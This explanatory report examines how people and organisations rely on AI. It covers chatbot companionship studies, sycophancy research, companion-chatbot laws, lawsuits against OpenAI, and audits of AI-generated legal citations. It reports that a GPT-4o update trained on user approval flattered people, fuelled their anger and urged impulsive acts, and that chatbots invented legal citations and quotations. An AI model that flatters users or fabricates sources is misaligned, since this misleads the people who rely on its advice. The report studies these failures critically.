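In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). To prove this allegation, the province would have to show what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel,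 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The magazine Mother Jones has since published what it describes as some of the conversations, without disclosing its sources (paNOW, 2026, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*).

The rarity of killings is a good argument against reporting every automatic flag to the police. Very few of the people who write violent things to a chatbot go on to kill anyone, so a threshold low enough to catch every killer would also send the police to a great many people who would not, including novelists and unhappy teenagers. The argument is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's decision not to report this account, because human reviewers had already looked at it and thought it serious enough to close. Such accounts are a much smaller group than the 100,000 false alarms in the example. According to the news report *Tumbler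 Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, an OpenAI official has since written that the company would now refer the same account to the police. As the headline suggests, closing the first account had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT.

To judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts came equally close to it and what happened to their owners. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues in the column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for openness about such decisions over more reports to the police. According to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which ones the police should see. The company would then no longer make that decision alone, but more strangers would see private conversations, including those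 of people who had done nothing wrong.

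## What protects people who rely on AI in private life?

Suppose a man who lives alone asks a chatbot whether the pain in his chest is indigestion and whether he should stop speaking to his brother after a quarrel, and chats with it most evenings for company. At work, a colleague might catch a mistake before it did harm, and a professional body could discipline him for carelessness. At home he has neither safeguard, and nobody else may ever know he relied on the chatbot.

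A doctor could give him the right answer about the chest pain, but he may have asked the chatbot so that he wouldn't have to call one. He can't look up an answer about the quarrel, and the chatbot has only his side of it. The evening chats contain nothing to accept or reject, so the four cases of right and wrong reliance don't cover them. Their risk is what Ibrahim and colleagues call emotional overdependence, an attachment to AI that may displace other people. It can develop even if the chatbot never says anything false.

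In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to be representative of the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of those who had used it this way used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and few used a product built for companionship.

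### When the chatbot takes your side

A friend might tell someone that he was in the wrong in a quarrel, but chatbots often don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

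Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or one more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable model were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again.

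The experiment measured intentions straight after a single conversation, so it can't show whether anyone later apologised. Some of the gap may come from the other model talking people out of their first view. Still, the experiment shows that people can prefer the model that leaves them less willing to make peace.

A company that trains its models on users' reactions can therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. In one stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

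For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, but the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two count equally.

Clicks also come too early to show whether advice was good. The man might give a thumbs-up to a harsh message the chatbot has drafted for his brother, long before his brother replies. Sharma and colleagues found that users often rated distorting conversations highly, which points to the same problem.

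OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

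### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to scan more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as loneliness or affection. It also compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of the mode's users. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority of the 4,076 survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

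In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

After adjusting for participants' starting levels, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. This result, which attracts the most attention, is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

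The randomised comparisons are less alarming. For the same amount of use, people whose chatbot had either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices led people to use the chatbot for longer (about six minutes a day compared with four), and the advantages faded with heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

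Surveys that follow people for a year also leave cause uncertain. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

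*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who remained heavily engaged had slightly lower wellbeing, and the difference was mainly linked to spending less time with other people in person. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

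The strongest causal evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who ran an experiment with the 2,028 adults in their survey. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions whose style ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the results for the warmer and colder versions.

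| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| **Sadness when conversations ended** | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| **Feeling understood by the AI** | 10.3 points higher |
| **Wish for AI companionship in future** | 5.8 points higher |
| **Helpfulness of the AI** | No clear difference |
| **Emotional health** | No difference (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
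| **Social health** | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations, −0.02 to 0.10) |

A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. So the trial all but rules out a large average effect, good or bad, of warmth on emotional health within a month.

But warmth did make people more attached, and the attachment lasted even as some of the enjoyment faded. At first people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at parting grew faster among people with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. It is reasonable to call this an early sign of dependence, but it is not an illness.

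Other experiments also give reason not to assume harm. In the trial reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But with so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

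These trials mostly followed ordinary adults who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. They provide little evidence about teenagers who talk to one for hours or people who are losing touch with reality, and researchers could not ethically assign such people to a chatbot they expected to do harm.

### What the safeguards achieve

Most evidence on safeguards covers what the chatbot writes, which is easier to measure than what happens to the person afterwards. There is even less evidence on break reminders. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions adding them to long sessions but gives no measure of their effect. Reminders may help people who have lost track of time, but they do little for those with nobody else to talk to.

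There is better evidence for referral to crisis help. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain GPT-5. In tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the kinds of conversation. The replies probably improved, but these results don't show how many people called a helpline or came to less harm.

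Even a rare problem affects many people when hundreds of millions use a system. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With the 700 million weekly users reported by Bengio and colleagues, each group would number about a million. Both of OpenAI's estimates are rough because detectors of rare conversations produce many false alarms.

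Age checks are meant to give children a more restricted service. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stricter limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included its first dedicated tests of how a model treats users under 18. A model that scores well on those tests protects a 14-year-old only if the system has identified her as under 18. Children can easily evade a check that relies on their stated age, and a check that requires documents also collects private information from adults.

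Kirk and colleagues' trial supports limits on companion behaviour, because colder versions produced less attachment and were just as helpful. But attachment was highest at a moderate level of warmth and lower when the AI was gushing, so a rule that made a gushing companion moderately warm could increase attachment. The coldest version also had a drawback, because 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to it at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

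Testing for emotional reliance before a model's release would address the gap that OpenAI found in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on such a test rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. That exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also used an AI model to mark the replies. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies, though they compared the October version with GPT-4o instead of the August version.

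Testing a chatbot's replies also cannot show whether people become attached to it over several weeks. Before a major change to a chatbot's personality, a provider could run a month-long trial like Kirk and colleagues', with a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot. This would delay the release by a month, but the delay is justified when the personality will reach hundreds of millions of people.

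### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* puts the penalties at up to $15,000 a day. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for minors. Users can sue under California's law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

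Other states have followed, but Oregon's and Washington's laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Washington's law will restrict "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which include imitating a romantic partner.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026. All eleven require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, generally every three hours, though some states require the three-hour reminders only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors.

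These reminders seem unlikely to do much. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 801 participants, flattering advice swayed people about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a person. A reminder might do more for a child, or for someone who believes the chatbot is conscious.

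The laws may also not cover much of people's emotional use of AI. Most exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, such as virtual assistants, but most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who sought company or support from AI used general-purpose products. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion will depend on each law's wording and how courts read it. The duty to refer people to crisis help is the most valuable part of these laws, and there is a good case for applying it to any chatbot the public uses.

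### The states' suits against OpenAI

Older laws against misleading consumers apply to ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion chatbot. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June.

*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. Some states also want limits on self-improving AI models, which has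 little to do with protecting ChatGPT's current users.

In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

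OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update gives some support to both sides. The company released the update because users liked it, even though some of its testers had doubts. But it began withdrawing the update within days and publicly explained what had gone wrong. The studies of heavy use are less help to either side, because an average effect close to zero among adults does not rule out severe harm to a few teenagers.

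### Protection or paternalism?

Adults have good reasons to want the state to leave their chatbots alone. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Someone who turns to a chatbot may have no friend awake at two in the morning and no therapist they can afford, so the alternative may be no help at all. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, describes good, neutral and bad outcomes. A strict rule to protect the people who are harmed would take something away from those who benefit.

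The main objection is that these products help create the preferences their makers claim to respect. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm AI made participants want more AI companionship but did not make them measurably healthier. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred the model that flattered them. If a company profits when people use its product for longer, their continued use is weak evidence that the product is good for them.

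This objection is stronger for advice than for company. The man who asks about his brother presumably wants to handle the quarrel well, so a less flattering model would serve an aim he already has. When he wants company, he may be looking for warmth, and the trials so far give no strong health reason to deny it to an ordinary adult. Regulators could let adults choose a warm personality while requiring providers to test it for dependence and to stop rewarding models just for keeping people talking. The case for stricter limits is much stronger for children, because they are less able to judge how a habit will harm them.

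## How do organisations check their own reliance on AI?

Unlike a person using a chatbot alone, a hospital has staff, managers and records, and can stop using a product. Konrad and colleagues argue that societies already use such institutions to control experts whose reasoning they can't inspect. Nobody can explain how a surgeon's brain produces each decision, but patients let her operate because she has passed examinations and practised under supervision. If her results are poor, the hospital can notice, patients can complain or sue, and a professional body can stop her from operating.

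Konrad and colleagues use this argument against people who want to keep AI out of fields like medicine until researchers can explain how a model works inside. They accept that such explanations are useful evidence, but deny that they settle whether to use a system. They cite a clinical study in which understanding a model was not enough to make its answers safe, with a 53-point gap between how well its internal activity registered hazards and how well its output did.

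The comparison with a surgeon has limits. A hospital can learn a lot about a surgeon from an examination because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones, but an AI model may do well at one task and badly at a very similar one. The same fault in a model can also appear in 50 hospitals at once, whereas a surgeon harms one patient at a time. And a provider can replace a model overnight, far faster than a surgeon's skills change. An organisation therefore needs narrower and more frequent checks on AI than on its staff.

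### Authorising a use, not a model

Konrad and colleagues propose that institutions authorise particular uses of a model, and that each use meet six conditions. The right-hand column shows how the conditions apply to the hospital's summary software.

| Condition | What the organisation has to show | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined scope** | How much of the real use falls within the authorised task | Logs confirm that doctors use the software to summarise records, not to choose drugs |
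| **Independent checks** | Someone can test the outputs against something else | Each line of a summary links to a page of the record |
| **Monitoring** | A plan that would detect failures after release | A pharmacist audits a random sample every month |
| **Accountability** | A named party is responsible | The medical director answers for the software |
| **Contestability** | People affected can get reasons and appeal | Patients can see a summary and have it corrected |
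| **Revocation** | Triggers for withdrawal, and someone who can act on them | After two missed allergies in a month, the chief pharmacist switches the software off |

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if it isn't. The lowest score decides:

> overall score = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

Suppose the hospital meets every condition except revocation, because nobody has decided who may switch the software off. Under the rule it scores 0 and may not use the software, whereas an equal-weight average would give it 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The rule makes sense because the conditions depend on one another. Even excellent monitoring, for example, is of little use if nobody can act on what it finds. A score of 1 allows the institution to consider the use but doesn't oblige it to go ahead.

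The scores are a weak measure because a hospital that audits ten summaries a year and one that audits a thousand might both score 1 for monitoring. Organisations can also score for documents under this definition, and documents are easier to produce than working safeguards.

Konrad and colleagues rate existing arrangements in five fields in the United States as high, medium or low on each condition, rather than yes or no. Every field has at least one low rating, such as monitoring in medicine and revocation in employment. If a low rating counts as 0, all five fields fail, so the rule gives medicine, which has three high ratings, the same result as criminal justice, which has four low ones. These ratings describe the general rules in each field, and a hospital can choose to monitor its software more closely than those rules require. Still, the yes-or-no rule seems better at showing an organisation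 what to repair next than at comparing organisations.

Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors to award the six scores and organisations to publish all six beside any total. That would help, but the assessors also need a minimum standard for each condition. For instance, they might give monitoring a 1 only if the hospital's plan would probably detect a doubling of the error rate within three months.

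### Owners, registers and challengers

An organisation can't authorise a use it doesn't know about, so it needs a register of its AI uses. For each one, the register can record the task, the model and its version, the people affected and a named owner. The owner has to know whether the software still does what the organisation approved it for. For example, if a hospital approves a tool for writing summaries and doctors start using it to draft discharge letters, the owner has to treat that as a new use.

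In a *second review*, another person checks the work, but a second signature doesn't prove that they did. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, five lawyers signed filings containing citations that AI had made up or misrepresented. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that nobody had checked the citations before filing and that all five had broken the rule on signing court documents. Four of them had to pay a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

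Reviewers also need enough time to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer received a brief at the last minute and it was filed with false citations. The judge found that he had also broken the professional rules, but sanctioned only his two colleagues.

US banks have a stronger version of second review. For 15 years, their regulators have encouraged them to subject the statistical models they use for lending and risk to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) defines this as critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Organisations are perhaps most likely to neglect standing. A junior analyst who correctly identifies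 a flaw in a model the head of lending favours may still be ignored. In the hospital, the challenger could be a senior pharmacist who doesn't report to the manager who bought the software.

The guidance also recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models and do further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original purpose. It advises banks to test models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Internal auditors then assess whether all this work is rigorous, generally without repeating it.

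However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot. It leaves banks to rely on their own risk management for the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, adds that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, and that they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also promised to ask banks for information about their use of generative AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described that request as planned.

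Other organisations can still adopt the principle of effective challenge. The regulators base it on supervisory experience and industry feedback, not on a comparison of banks with and without it, so the guidance doesn't show how many bad decisions effective challenge prevents.

### Testing the checkers with planted errors

Many organisations rely on their staff to catch AI's mistakes, and they can test whether staff do so by running drills with planted errors. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

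As in training, the hospital's pharmacist could remove facts from some summaries of old records and leave others intact. Doctors would spend the usual four minutes reviewing each one. Using old records keeps patients safe, though doctors may guess it's a drill and take more care than usual. Doing this in live work is more realistic, but it's safe only if someone is ready to restore the missing fact before a doctor acts on the summary.

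A small drill gives only a rough estimate. If doctors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. The hospital could plant 100 errors by giving ten to each of ten doctors. That would measure the ward's catch rate fairly well, but ten errors are far too few to judge any one doctor.

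The pharmacist should also count rejected sound summaries, or a ward could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

The choice of planted errors also affects the results. An absurd dose is easier to spot than a missing allergy, so a manager who wants good results could plant only absurd doses. It is safer for someone independent to choose the errors, preferably from real ones found in audits.

### Auditing a random sample

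Drills measure the people, while an audit of real outputs measures what the software and the people produce together. An auditor picks finished summaries at random and compares each with the full record. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors is

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the auditor checks 150 summaries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of this result would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2%, but it can't claim that the rate is zero, or even as low as 1%. When a check finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of summaries checked.

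The table shows what a hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a year could conclude from samples of different sizes if it found no errors in them, assuming each summary takes ten minutes to audit.

| Summaries audited, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Faulty summaries a year at that limit | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 5.8% | About 1,160 | 8 hours |
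| **150** | 2.0% | About 400 | 25 hours |
| **500** | 0.6% | About 120 | 83 hours |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | About 20 | 500 hours |

Even if an audit of 150 summaries finds no faults, there could still be about 400 faulty summaries a year. That may be acceptable if most of the faults are trivial, but not if each one omits an allergy.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she catches only half the errors, a clean sample of 150 supports an error rate below about 4%, not 2%. The calculation also assumes a random sample, so she will learn very little if she lets each ward choose which summaries to submit.

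A random sample can also miss a problem concentrated in a few records. Suppose 5% of records contain scanned letters and the software omits something from a fifth of those records. The overall error rate is 1%, and a sample of 150 would contain no errors about 22% of the time. If the auditor instead took 150 records with scanned letters, she would almost certainly find the fault. A sensible audit therefore combines a random sample of all records with a larger sample of the cases most likely to go wrong. The hospital has to repeat the audit when the provider changes the model.

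### What sanctions have done in the courts

Courts offer the best-documented test of institutional checking. Opposing lawyers have a motive to look for mistakes, judges can punish those who make them, and the results are public. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. People without a lawyer account for a further 885.

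Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a fine or an order to pay costs, with some entries in both groups. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* mentions a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit.

The typical fine for citing invented cases is too small to make checking worthwhile by itself. Suppose checking a filing's citations takes half an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $150. If 5% of unchecked filings contain an invented case, and courts catch half of these and fine each lawyer $3,000, skipping the check costs an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75 in fines per filing. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension may deter lawyers more than the fine.

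Sanctions have not stopped the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites courts that increased penalties because lighter ones had failed to deter, and describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. It is harder to tell whether sanctions have slowed the problem. Entries involving American lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and the 2026 pace is a little over twice that of 2025. Growth may have slowed because lawyers are learning, or because courts have stopped writing about every case.

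AI use has also grown. One in five complaints now contains AI-generated text, according to research described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. If sanctions had halved the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations while the number of AI-assisted filings quadrupled, the number with invented citations would still have doubled. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the database cannot show whether sanctions work.

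Courts seem to have given lawyers a reason to own up. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts suggesting they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. In Colorado, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern received a suspension of a year and a day but did not have to serve most of it.

### A firm that had the right policy

Pfefferkorn's study of 114 American cases found that about 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Small firms make up much of the profession, so this doesn't necessarily show that larger firms' controls work, and a case in Delaware shows how those controls can fail.

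In January 2026 a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* that contained fabricated quotations. When the other side pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of what the cases had decided. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in its order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. It required the firm to explain its AI policy and training.

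Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and where more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. A partner who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check for a brief to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards. She decided that sending him on a course would be redundant, since he already led the firm's training.

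Sparing the firm was fairer than treating it like one that had done nothing, and it gives other firms a reason to write policies and train their staff. But if a policy and a training record are enough to protect a firm, it has little reason to find out whether the policy and training work. A court could also ask whether a firm had ever audited a sample of its filings, and what it found.

The cases cited in the Delaware brief were real, which made the errors harder to spot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the claim it was cited for. A rule requiring lawyers only to confirm that each case exists would not catch these errors.

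Software may take over the easier part of checking citations, which is confirming that the cited sources exist. In a test reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an AI agent caught all the non-existent citations but only 84% of the passages that misrepresented a source. Demir tested whether AI models could match a passage in a judgment to the right legal holding. He removed the right answer from 1,670 of the questions, and on these the six general-purpose language models still chose a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. Accepting the best model's answer only when a different type of model agreed halved its wrong citations but left more questions for a person to resolve. A firm could use such tools to decide which citations a lawyer should read first.

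### Deloitte's partial refund

In court, the opposing side looks for errors, but most organisations' work doesn't face that scrutiny. In mid-2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for about A$440,000. The report assessed a computer system that helps to impose penalties on people receiving unemployment benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One of the non-existent works was a book attributed to a law professor at his own university.

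Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Two large organisations, the seller of the assurance work and the department that bought it, missed errors that a simple audit would probably have caught. If one reference in ten was false, checking 20 at random would have given an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference. Rudge, an outsider, found the errors because he knew the subject. Publication therefore worked as a check, but only after the department had accepted the report. An internal memo with the same errors might never have reached an outside reader who knew the subject.

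Rudge also observed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. As in the Delaware case, correcting the citations was easier than establishing whether the text they supported was true. A client could reasonably ask for evidence that the text is true before accepting a correction.

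### When oversight protects the tool

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring people to oversee an AI system can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 oversight policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes flawed tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

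In the criminal case *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, subject to limits and warnings. According to Konrad and colleagues, later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than a simple model using two facts about each person. Warning judges may make it easier to defend using the scores, but it does not make the scores more accurate.

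Green proposes that an agency first justify using the tool at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval. Relins and Birks ask for similar evidence before police forces use general-purpose AI.

Green's critique also challenges Konrad and colleagues. They accept that some decisions can't be reliably checked, and would bar AI from making those decisions alone, but would let it support a named person who takes responsibility. If that person can't tell good advice from bad, the arrangement has the fault Green describes.

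Human decisions without AI can also be bad, and nobody makes an agency prove that its existing methods work. A tool with weak oversight might therefore still be an improvement, which is the obvious objection to Green. An agency that believes this can openly compare the tool with its existing methods, but it can't fairly rely on human review as a safeguard without testing it.

Most of Green's evidence concerns government tools that predate today's chatbots, but the experiments on doctors and on people supervising agents support the same conclusion. The requirement for evidence is also practical, because the hospital's directors could run a drill before they count doctors' checks as a safeguard. If doctors with four minutes per patient catch only a fifth of the missing allergies, the directors would have to give them more time, add a different check, or not use the software. Requiring democratic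 approval for every such product would be excessive, but it makes more sense for tools that affect people's liberty or income.

### Cost, box-ticking and unofficial use

Compliance teams, which make sure that their organisations obey laws and rules, are "nearly three times as likely" to report a regulatory fine if they skip checks on AI outputs, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). This correlation doesn't show that AI errors caused the fines. Organisations that skip these checks may be careless in other ways, and a team that has just been fined may be more willing to admit its lapses.

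Companies that pay for such surveys may also have an interest in the results. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) found that more than 83% of respondents used AI, while only about 25% said their organisations had a strong governance framework. konaAI sells AI software for compliance work, so it benefits if readers worry about that gap.

The costs of checking are easier to estimate. At $120 an hour, auditing 150 summaries costs the hospital $3,000, and having a second doctor review all 20,000 would cost $400,000. Any hospital can afford sampling, but it won't protect patients whose summaries fall outside the sample. A lawyer who practises alone has no colleague to act as a challenger. She could swap reviews with another practitioner, or she could use software to check that her citations exist and read the important cases herself.

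Box-ticking is hard to prevent. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) acknowledges the criticism that people may treat a completed checklist as proof that a system is acceptable. In the three-hour training sessions it describes, small groups use a checklist to start a discussion and then decide which problems are most serious. This should make people think harder, but a busy manager can also turn a discussion into a formality. Results are harder to fake than procedures. Someone can write "doctors review all summaries" in a register without checking whether they do, but recording how many planted errors the doctors caught last quarter requires somebody to run the drill.

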